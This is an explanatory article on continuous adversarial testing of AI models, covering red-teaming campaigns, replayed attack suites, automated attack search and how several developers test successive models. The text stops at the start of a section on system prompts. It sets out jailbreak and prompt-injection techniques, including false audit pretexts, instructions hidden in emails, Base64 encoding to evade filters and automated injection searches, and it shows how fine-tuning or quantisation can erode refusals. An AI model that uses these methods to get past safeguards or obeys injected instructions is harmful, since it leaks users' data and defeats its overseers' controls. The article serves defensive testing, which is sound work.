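# From one-off red-teaming campaigns to continuous automated adversarial testing of AI models

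## What is adversarial regression testing, and how does it differ from a red-teaming campaign?

Adversarial regression testing checks whether an AI system has lost a defence it once had. Developers keep an attack suite, a stored set of adversarial test cases with rules for scoring the responses, and rerun it whenever the system changes. The method combines two older practices, red teaming and regression testing. Red teaming means attacking a system to find failures before others exploit them. Regression testing comes from ordinary software development, where a "regression" is a fault that a change introduces or brings back.

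A red-teaming campaign, by contrast, has a fixed start, end and scope. It usually takes place before a launch, and its testers look mainly for failures that nobody has recorded yet.

A hypothetical shop runs a customer-support chatbot that can look up orders, using a language model rented from an AI developer. During a red-teaming campaign before launch, a tester finds that the chatbot refuses to show one customer another customer's order, but complies when the tester says the request is part of an audit. The shop stores the audit request as a test case, fixes the chatbot and confirms that the chatbot now refuses it. Some months later, the developer updates the underlying model and the audit request works again, even though the shop has changed nothing.

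### Attacks, judges and success rates

The audit request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The person typing a jailbreak is usually the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. For example, someone could plant such an instruction in a delivery note, and the chatbot would read it while helping an innocent customer find a parcel.

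AI developers can test a model at each checkpoint, a saved state of the model during or after training. The shop has access only to the version on offer, and may not learn when that version changes. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) noted that OpenAI had updated its gpt-3.5-turbo model twice without any sign visible to the developers who built on it.

Every test also needs a judge, which decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge decides produced the unwanted behaviour. If 10 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 5%.

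Many studies that report success rates count attack goals instead of attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The attacker gets several tries at each goal, and one success is enough. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* where *p* is 1%. With 90 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, although the attack is no stronger. Readers therefore need to know the number of tries per goal to interpret a success rate.

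### The software practice and why it transfers imperfectly

The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added a test that would expose it. They have added thousands of tests this way. The tests catch old bugs that come back, which can happen when a programmer loses a fix while merging two versions of the code or repeats the original mistake when redesigning a feature. Keeping a test takes little effort, and its result is normally clear because the same input should give the same correct output, and any other output signals a bug.

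The shop can copy much of this. It can put an invented customer with an invented order into a test copy of its database, send the stored audit request, and mark the case as failed if the invented order number appears in the reply. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends planting fictitious names and record numbers for this purpose. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of attacks on AI agents (models that act through software tools), likewise gives its judge a specific token, web address or destination to look for. Such checks leave little room for dispute, but they can miss leaks. A chatbot that describes the order's contents and delivery address without quoting its number would pass.

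Even with a clean check, the software analogy weakens in several places, most obviously because a model's outputs vary between runs. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. At temperature zero, where outputs should in principle be fixed, it still changed for 5–12%. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in computation and partly to inconsistency in the judge that assigned the verdicts. The percentages may not hold for the largest current systems, but testers face the same problem with any model whose outputs vary. If the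 audit request now leaks an order once in a hundred tries, a single rerun will nearly always miss the leak.

Deciding whether a model responded correctly also requires judgement, unlike checking a database result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three small models. A keyword judge, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored 144 of the 150 cases as successful. A language model following written criteria for useful harmful content scored 4 as successful. Part of the gap came from responses that merely translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor any help. The researchers found 31 of these among the 50 final responses they read from one model.

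A language model used as a judge also adds randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count as a success. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero.

The biggest difference from software regression testing is that countless phrasings can trigger the same weakness in a language model. A programmer who fixes a database bug can normally point to the faulty code and explain why the fix covers every input that reaches it, but nobody can do that for the audit weakness. If the shop adds an instruction about audits, or the AI developer trains the model on examples like the stored one, the chatbot might refuse the recorded sentence but still obey a request that mentions a "compliance review", or the same request in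 Portuguese. A passing test shows only that the chatbot refused the recorded sentence on that run.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a regression. Ma and colleagues compared five GPT-3.5 models, now long superseded, on recognising toxic comments. Across updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, and updates that raised overall accuracy almost always broke at least one previously correct answer. They concluded that testers should set thresholds for groups of similar cases, since single cases flip too often and an overall average hides too much. That seems right for classification, where everyone expects some errors, but it fits a privacy leak less well. The shop could sensibly track a success rate across a group of audit-like requests and still treat one confirmed disclosure of a real customer's order as a failure.

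### Campaign, static replay and adaptive search

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI organises campaigns with outside experts. The organisers choose participants based on their open questions about the model, decide which version participants may use, and give them instructions and an interface. Participants document what they find, usually with the full exchange and a rating of the risk. Staff then determine whether each example breaks an existing policy or whether the company needs a new one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign takes a lot of time and money, and that its findings describe the system at only one moment. One remedy they describe is to turn the participants' prompts into automated tests that staff can repeat quickly and cheaply.

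Static replay reruns those tests by sending the stored attacks unchanged to a new version of the system. In Zhou's framework, a frozen suite runs automatically after a change of model, a change to the prompts or document search, or a major update to the documents the system draws on. Testers compare the results with the previous baseline, looking for broken constraints, such as a weaker refusal or a leaked identifier, rather than differences in wording. Replay makes results comparable between versions. If the attacks, the judge and the number of tries all stay the same, a clear rise in successful attacks probably comes from the change to the system. However, replay cannot follow up on what the system reveals. If the chatbot refuses the audit request but adds a revealing remark about who may see orders, the suite moves on to its next case.

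Adaptive search follows such leads, because each response shapes the next attempt. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Microsoft Research. A "Challenger" model writes a test, the target responds, and a judge scores the result. The system stores the score and uses it to choose the next test, dividing its budget between types of risk it has barely examined and types that have already produced failures. The attacker in *AgentRedBench* works on a smaller scale. It gets five attempts and revises its attack after reading the judge's written verdict on the earlier ones.

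Adaptive search produces a collection of successful attacks, ideally with a record of how each one arose. The share of attempts that succeeded is harder to use. Zhang and colleagues warn that their search deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so its failure rate does not estimate how often failures occur in real use. Comparing model versions is also difficult because each search will send different attacks, and a higher count for the later version may reflect a luckier search rather than a weaker model.

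| | Campaign | Static replay | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Discover and understand unrecorded failures | Check whether recorded attacks work on a new version | Find attacks that work now, including variants nobody has stored |
| Timing | A fixed period, usually before launch | After each relevant change | On a schedule or before a release, until the budget runs out |
| Cost | High, mostly expert time | Low per run: calls to the target, plus scoring | Higher than replay: calls to attacker, target and judge, plus review of the finds |
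| Output | Documented examples, risk ratings, policy questions, new test cases | Pass or fail for each case, and a rate to set against the last run | Successful attacks and their history; rates that are hard to compare |

Writers use "continuous" for both replay and search, which causes much confusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends continuous red teaming, and implements it for each release with a regression suite, built from discovered attacks, that every new deployment must pass. This is static replay with a release gate, a rule that blocks or flags a release when results cross a threshold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, uses "continuous red teaming" to mean automated loops that generate new attacks from diverse families and evaluate them. Zhang and colleagues also call their adaptive search continuous. A company that advertises "continuous red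 teaming" could therefore be rerunning the same 300 prompts every night or searching for new attacks, and only searching can produce an attack that is not already on file.

Red-teaming and regression testing work well together. Zhou proposes an exploration stage, in which people or automated attackers look for successful attacks, and a consolidation stage, in which testers turn some of those attacks into reproducible cases. SQLite's developers have long done something similar. They run a fuzzer, a program that feeds mutated inputs to the database to find faults, on about 500 million cases a day. A separate tool reruns a few thousand of the most interesting past cases whenever someone runs the standard tests. Another fuzzer, run by Google, no longer finds old bugs in SQLite but occasionally finds one in new code, which is a good reason to keep searching after the known faults are gone.

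### Four levels at which a failure can be new

Whether a test has found something "new" depends on what the tester compares. The shop's chatbot could fail in a new way at any of four levels:

- **New wording of a known tactic.** The chatbot refuses the audit request but gives in to a "compliance review". The tactic, a false claim of official purpose, is the same.
- **New tactic.** An attacker drops the official pretext and extracts the order piece by piece, through a series of questions that each look harmless.
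- **New point of entry.** The attack arrives through a channel that nobody had tested, such as the delivery note that the chatbot reads while helping someone else.
- **New unwanted behaviour.** The chatbot does a different kind of harm. It issues a refund to a stranger, say, when testers had only ever checked for leaks.

Other papers draw similar distinctions under different names. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to AI agents, separates the payload (the adversarial input), the attack surface (the interface or content that delivers it) and the attack objective (the violation the attacker wants). These correspond roughly to wording, point of entry and behaviour. Zhang and colleagues add the level missing from that scheme, attack strategies, which they list separately from the things that can go wrong.

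OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns provide examples of the larger kinds of novelty. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers got past the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexual content by using "visual synonyms", a tactic those defences did not cover. Testers of GPT-4o's voice features found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A suite of stored jailbreaks scored only for forbidden text would have had no rule for detecting this new unwanted behaviour.

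The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. A request that claims to come from the police might be a new wording of the audit trick or a new tactic, depending on how broadly one defines "false authority", and a team that defines its categories narrowly will report more discoveries from the same results. One attack can also be new at several levels. The shop's regression is not new at any level, because the same words sent through the same chat window release the same data after the model update. It is still an active leak, and static replay can catch it with the fewest resources.

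## How did AI developers move from launch campaigns to repeated automated attacks?

### The expert campaigns of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI began inviting outside experts to attack its models before launch in early 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company had earlier made preliminary risk assessments for the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. People did most of the work in the early exercises, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). OpenAI later ran campaigns for GPT-4, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

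The organisers chose experts to suit the model. For GPT-4 they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they focused more on misleading images and bias in how the generator depicts people. Testing GPT-4 took six months, a figure critics later cited against the company.

Some of this work continued after the campaign. GPT-4's red-teamers found that the model could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which turns data into ordinary letters, digits and symbols. A filter that searches for forbidden words will miss them in that form. OpenAI followed up with evaluations in which GPT-4 had to encrypt or compress text and another model had to recover it.

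For DALL-E 3, OpenAI built something closer to an attack suite. Open-ended testing had exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. The company picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the red-teamers had used. A language model rewrites each user's request before DALL-E 3 draws anything, so the test could stop at that step. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model had refused the prompt or rewritten it enough to satisfy the policy. Such a test is easy to repeat because nobody has to inspect pictures, but it could miss an innocent-looking request that still yields a harmful image.

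Anthropic's best-documented early campaign covered only biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work, including more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. Anthropic and the experts first defined which information, in what combination, would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Anthropic judged that the help this gave an attacker was probably small but growing quickly.

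The project produced quantitative evaluations, changes to training that reduced harmful answers, and filters that Anthropic had already added to its public model. The team also finished with a longer list of experiments than it had started with. Anthropic wanted to measure, on each new generation of models, how much faster someone could work towards a harmful goal with a model than with a search engine. More generally, it named automated, repeatable evaluations built on expert knowledge as an important objective of the project. It expected secrecy to be the main obstacle, since a good test of dangerous biology contains hazardous information.

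Developers wanted reusable tests almost from the start. Over the next three years, they came to need those tests more and could automate more of the attacks.

### Why campaigns could not keep up

OpenAI named the pace of releases as a reason to automate. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of the company's current automated attacker, covers roughly six months in which its production models went from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. A campaign as long as GPT-4's that began with GPT-5.3 would have finished around the time GPT-5.6 came out.

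Manual red-teaming also takes a lot of expert time. Anthropic advised developers to allow more than 100 hours of combined work by subject experts and model specialists in each field. At that rate, covering ten fields takes over 1,000 hours for one model, and much of the work must be repeated for the next. Ahmad and colleagues expect each hour to achieve less as models improve, because judging whether an advanced answer is dangerous requires more knowledge and a well-defended model takes longer to jailbreak. They also point to the strain on red-teamers, who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material.

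Then models gained tools, which opened more routes for prompt injection. An assistant that can fetch a user's email also reads what strangers have written, and current models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read, as Shi, Lin and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). OpenAI lists web pages, connected apps, local files, tool responses and code repositories as other places where an attacker can plant text. A tester who finds an injection that works in an email must still test it in each of the others.

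The older tests did not cover this problem because they checked whether a model would write harmful content. Forwarding an email is an acceptable task for an assistant, and only the source of the instruction can make it wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that even a model that never writes harmful content could obey an injected command.

Developers can also make a model more resistant by training it on attacks, but a red-teaming campaign produces too few examples, with too little variety, to help much. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building automated attackers, along with the time human exercises take.

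Early automated attackers were a poor replacement for people. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that they usually either repeated well-known tactics or produced novel attacks that failed. Its researchers tried having one capable model propose goals for the attacker and training a second model to reach them, rewarding it both for succeeding and for differing from past attempts. OpenAI published this work on the same day as the paper by Ahmad and colleagues on human campaigns, and presented the two approaches as complements.

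### The dispute over testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. People involved in the work complained that tests were less thorough and resources too few, and blamed competition for the rush. One current tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

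OpenAI had committed to specialised tests of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the newspaper also reported that it had run them only on older and less capable models. These tests require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning, which here means extra training to reveal how much help a determined misuser could get from the model.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI cited efficiency gains from automated testing. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and it defended its use of near-final checkpoints, which a former employee had called bad practice.

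Automation can justify part of the reduction in testing time. A machine can send several thousand stored prompts and score the replies in hours, which once took a team weeks. But specialised misuse tests are slow because someone has to assemble the data, train the model and consult the experts, and rerunning a jailbreak suite does none of that. GPT-4's six months of testing also don't establish how long testing should take, because GPT-4 was only one model and was tested when the methods were new. Without a side-by-side list of the tests run on GPT-4 and o3, outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost time was repetition and how much was exploration.

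That same month OpenAI issued a new version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it had built a growing suite of automated evaluations to match its faster pace, and that experts would continue to do "deep dives". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the plan as cheap evaluations that can scale, plus rigorous studies at longer intervals. The framework mainly covers what a model can do, for instance in biology, so frequent evaluations under it are good evidence that OpenAI automated its testing but weaker evidence that it keeps re-attacking its safeguards. Evidence of repeated attacks has to come from how each developer describes them.

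### Google: attacks across three generations of Gemini

Google runs one automated programme to test Gemini against its content rules and another to test it against prompt injection. The content programme is an adaptive search in which Gemini models serve as both attacker and judge. The attackers write in ordinary language and have no access to the target's internals. Google steers them with policy guidelines, topical subjects and past escalations, so new attacks draw on earlier failures. The system produces thousands of useful examples an hour.

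Shi and colleagues describe the programme against prompt injection. In the main scenario, Gemini can read and send a user's emails, and the earlier conversation contains an invented secret, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if Gemini then makes a tool call that sends the secret to the attacker. A program can check for the secret, as it could for the shop's invented order number.

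The attacker does not know the secret or the conversation, so a useful injection has to work in many conversations. Google's automated attackers search for one by testing candidates on *N* invented examples. When they can see only the model's outputs, they try to minimise

*L*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × (number of examples in which injection *x* fails).

An injection that fails in 30 of 100 examples has a loss of 0.3. Google then tests the best injection on 500 conversations that the search never used, in case it only works on the examples used to find it.

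Google uses three methods to search for successful injections. Actor Critic has a model rewrite the injection, guided by the target's estimated probability of complying. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also rewrites the injection in natural language, often as role-play, but uses only the target's replies. The table gives the success rates for all three methods and the violations that the content programme found. Lower figures are better. The injection rates for Gemini 1.5 are calculated from the changes that Google reported for later models.

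| Gemini version | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Dangerous content | Unhelpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 96.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 Pro | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | 52.0% | 75.4% | 64.8% | – | – |
| 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 98.4% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 4.2% | 53.6% | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 63.8% | 30.8% | 24.3% | 6.1% |

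The 2.0 Flash row is a good reason to test each method separately. Two attacks were less effective than on 1.5 Flash, while TAP's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Google attributes TAP's rise to the newer model being more capable and therefore better at following the imaginative scenarios that TAP generates. Shi and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not by itself make a model more secure, and that a weak model may resist an attack only because it cannot follow the instructions.

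Google added training on prompt injections for Gemini 2.5, and all three attack methods (Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP) succeeded less often than they had against the matching 1.5 model. Google described 2.5 Pro as less resilient than 2.5 Flash. That holds for Actor Critic and Beam Search, but TAP succeeded more often against Flash. Two of the three methods still extracted the secret from 2.5 Pro more than 60% of the time. However, these tests target the model alone, and Google's products add further safeguards around it.

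The content figures need more caution. The rate of dangerous content rose only slightly between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, which may not reflect a real change. The attacking models also belong to the same family that Google is improving, so they are harder to hold constant between versions.

Google also uses fixed evaluation sets, which can give the opposite result. Automated scoring found that policy violations in replies to images were 6.4% higher for 2.5 Flash than for 1.5 Flash. Google had deliberately made the newer models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and its reviewers found that the flagged replies were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. Without that review, the automated score would have suggested that the newer model was simply less safe.

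Shi and colleagues say the injection attacks "run continuously against past, current, and future versions of Gemini". Google also runs safety evaluations continuously during reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Before a release, staff outside the development team run a separate set of tests and withhold the individual prompts from the developers so that they can't tune the model to them. The results go to the council that reviews releases. Google updates these prompts as risks change, and accepts that this makes it hard to compare model families strictly.

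### Amazon: a feedback loop and tests during the build

Amazon tests its Nova models with an automated attacker called FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming). FLIRT starts with prompts that human evaluators have marked as likely to draw a prohibited response. It shows some of them to a language model as examples and asks for more. It then sends the new prompts to Nova and uses the ones that succeed as examples in the next round, stopping after a set number of rounds. Amazon runs this loop for every category of risk, and also uses it to find harmless requests that Nova refuses.

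People supply the raw material for this loop. For the first Nova models, Amazon's own red team collected more than 300 attack techniques, and the outside firm ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Amazon kept adding red-teaming results to its internal benchmarks, partly to make sure that later models did not regress on risks it had already found, which amounts to adversarial regression testing.

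For Nova 2, released in late 2025, Amazon upgraded the automated framework to run tests in several languages, with several kinds of input, and against agents. It also adapted the framework to the new speech and image features. Human red teaming continued inside the company and at specialist firms.

*Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, contains the clearest statement from any developer about checkpoints. It describes a collaboration between Amazon and the testing company Chatterbox Labs on the same generation of models. After every major checkpoint, they ran Chatterbox's automated attacks on the new version. Testers from both companies studied the results and described the model's weaknesses in general terms to the training team, which tried to fix them before the next round.

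Chatterbox installed its software on Amazon's machines because handing an unfinished model to an outside company is slow and sometimes impossible. The software used a fixed set of prompts to compare versions of the model. It could also modify a prompt step by step until the attack succeeded or the list of modifications ran out. Amazon never saw the prompts, which was meant to stop the training team from fixing only the test cases and leaving the underlying weakness in place.

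Dupuy and colleagues report that safety did not improve steadily from build to build the way capability usually does. The team had to keep adjusting the balance between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. This is a strong reason to test during the build, since a good result at one checkpoint does not guarantee a good result at the next. The paper is short, though, and gives no scores to show how large the swings were. Dupuy and colleagues also come from the two companies with an interest in the arrangement.

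Red Hat confirms in a poster on the same project that the tests ran frequently and included early checkpoints. Amazon's broader statements are less specific. In a transparency report to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, Amazon says only that it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis".

### OpenAI: attack models inside the training process

OpenAI has gone furthest in making automated attacks part of model development. It says it has used a series of attack models in training each production model since GPT-5.3. The latest, GPT‑Red, searches for attacks adaptively. OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and keeps it separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its attack capabilities.

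Once a model has been trained on an attack, its resistance to that attack is little evidence of how well it will resist others. OpenAI therefore also tests its models with GPT‑Red in held-out environments, where it reports that attack success rates have fallen with successive releases.

OpenAI also reruns sets of difficult prompts on new models and publishes the scores in system cards, which describe how a model was tested. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI introduced harder tests, called "Production Benchmarks", because models were close to the maximum score on the earlier ones. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models still handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

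OpenAI's card for the next model in the series, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, compares it with earlier models on these benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking overall, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. For the older models, OpenAI reports scores from their latest versions, which it warns may differ slightly from those published at launch. This is better than reusing the launch scores, because the older models may have changed since. The card also reports tests in which a simulated user attacks the model over a conversation, so OpenAI's routine comparisons now include more than static prompts.

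Some human testing is also no longer tied to launches. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI describes this work as an ongoing collaboration rather than an exercise for one release.

### Anthropic: the same audit for successive models

Anthropic's main repeated test is an automated behavioural audit, in which one model investigates another and a third acts as judge. According to the summary page *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. The investigator can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent the results of tool calls, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. The judge then scores the target on about 30 aspects of its behaviour, including safety and honesty.

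This design combines static replay with adaptive search. Every model starts from the same scenarios, but the investigator can take each conversation in a different direction. The shared scenarios make models easier to compare than in a free search, though no two models face exactly the same words. The audit is also broader than an attack suite because some scenarios test for misconduct that no attacker has asked for.

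Anthropic uses the audit to rank new models against old ones. It reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though an improvement on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. One reason is that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, the same weakness the shop's chatbot showed when it believed a stranger who mentioned an audit.

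Results on the other tests were mixed. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. Anthropic released the model and published the regressions. A repeated test can thus inform a release decision without automatically blocking a model that scores lower on one measure but has improved on others.

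Most of these results describe finished models. Unless the system card states otherwise, Anthropic evaluates the final snapshots (saved versions) of its models. However, outside evaluators test different iterations, including versions without harmlessness training, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on Anthropic's monitoring of behaviour during training. Such monitoring can reveal problems early, but it is not the same as running a standard suite of attacks on each snapshot. The card for Mythos 5.1 also has a section on consulting checkpoints, but this is part of the model welfare assessment.

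Anthropic has separately automated attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it reported running a new automated red-teaming system against three generations of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Each search took 24 to 48 hours, whereas Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, had taken weeks to months. At that speed, a developer can attack a new classifier before releasing it and still have time to respond.

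### Does anyone test every checkpoint?

None of these four companies publicly says it runs a full attack suite on every checkpoint. Amazon comes closest, testing after every "major" checkpoint, but it does not define "major". Google's continuous attacks cover past, current and future versions of Gemini, which could mean every saved version or a few chosen ones. OpenAI ties its attack models to production releases, and Anthropic ties most of its published results to final snapshots.

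Developers have good reasons not to test every checkpoint. Many exist only so that training can resume after a hardware failure, as on Amazon's clusters, and nobody intends to release them. Developers also already know that a version from before safety training would fail most attacks. A sensible programme would probably run a small, quick set of tests often and save the full suite and the searches that need the most computation for versions that might reach users. The descriptions from Google and OpenAI fit that pattern, but neither company has published a schedule that confirms it.

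If a developer tests a model only at major checkpoints and a defence weakens between two of them, the developer won't find out until the second, after many changes to the data and training. It then has to go back through the versions in between, if it kept them, to find the cause.

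## Which changes to a model or application call for a new test run?

A defence can weaken when someone changes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the text it receives, or the software around it. Researchers have measured the effects of further training and of lower numerical precision in some detail. The best evidence that a new system prompt can weaken a defence is a public incident. Before-and-after measurements are hard to find for new tools, changed filters and silent updates, so the reasons for retesting after these changes come mostly from how the systems work.

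### Further training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on examples of a particular task. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that this can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. They used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

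Even a little training on harmless data can make a model much less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 harmless training examples raised the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. The same amount of training reduced a comparable model's accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so a team that checked only ordinary performance could easily miss the damage.

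Guo and colleagues found that refusals collapsed to a similar degree whether they fine-tuned models on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. This counts against an earlier explanation that a few unusual examples push the weights against the safety training, and it means that removing suspicious examples is unlikely to solve the problem. The group's measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that its tendency to comply overrides this in the last layers. That would explain why the damage was easy to reverse. Training on a few safety examples restored refusals, and starting each reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training.

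The 85.7% is a worst case, from models that the researchers could train and inspect freely. For commercial models, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports attack success rates of 59.13% on GPT-4o and 70.20% on GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. The researchers designed that data to weaken refusals, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an honest customer would weaken them by accident. They do show that screening training data for harmful content cannot replace testing the resulting model.

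Further training can also produce behaviour that a jailbreak suite does not test for. The paper on audio models cites an experiment in which training on the narrow task of writing insecure code led to broad misbehaviour in up to 50% of cases. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore rerun its attack suite and test ordinary conversations too.

### Lower precision

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The rounding errors are small, but they can change the first few words of a reply, which often determine whether the model refuses. Third parties often make these copies. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that they usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

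Kaya compared three small models (3 to 4 billion parameters) with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits on a harsher test, in which Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

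Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in other ways. Random errors had almost no effect on average, whereas reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on the specific errors in each copy, and the number of bits does not predict it.

A team can't rely on quality scores either. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Another format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, and Kaya also found no shift with it. Q4_K_M is therefore a safer choice, though Kadadekar still rejected one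 of the six copies.

Averages across models can hide these changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), models refused on average 18.6% of harmless requests at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits. But one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

An operator can also lower precision without touching the weights. While generating text, a model keeps a working memory of the conversation, the KV cache, and operators compress it to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates for 520 harmful requests at different levels of compression:

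| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 6.5% |

The change is abrupt and occurs at 3 bits for DeepSeek-7B but at 2 bits for the others. Even when the overall rate is stable, results on individual prompts can change. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused and began refusing a similar number of others. Some of that is noise, since even Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3–10% of prompts without changing the overall rate.

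All these models are small or medium-sized and openly available. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose the precision at which they run them, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

### A new system prompt: Grok in July 2025

A system prompt contains the standing instructions an application sends to the model before the user's message. Editing it can remove a prohibition or add an instruction that conflicts with one. The edit takes effect immediately and requires no training, so it is easy to treat as minor.

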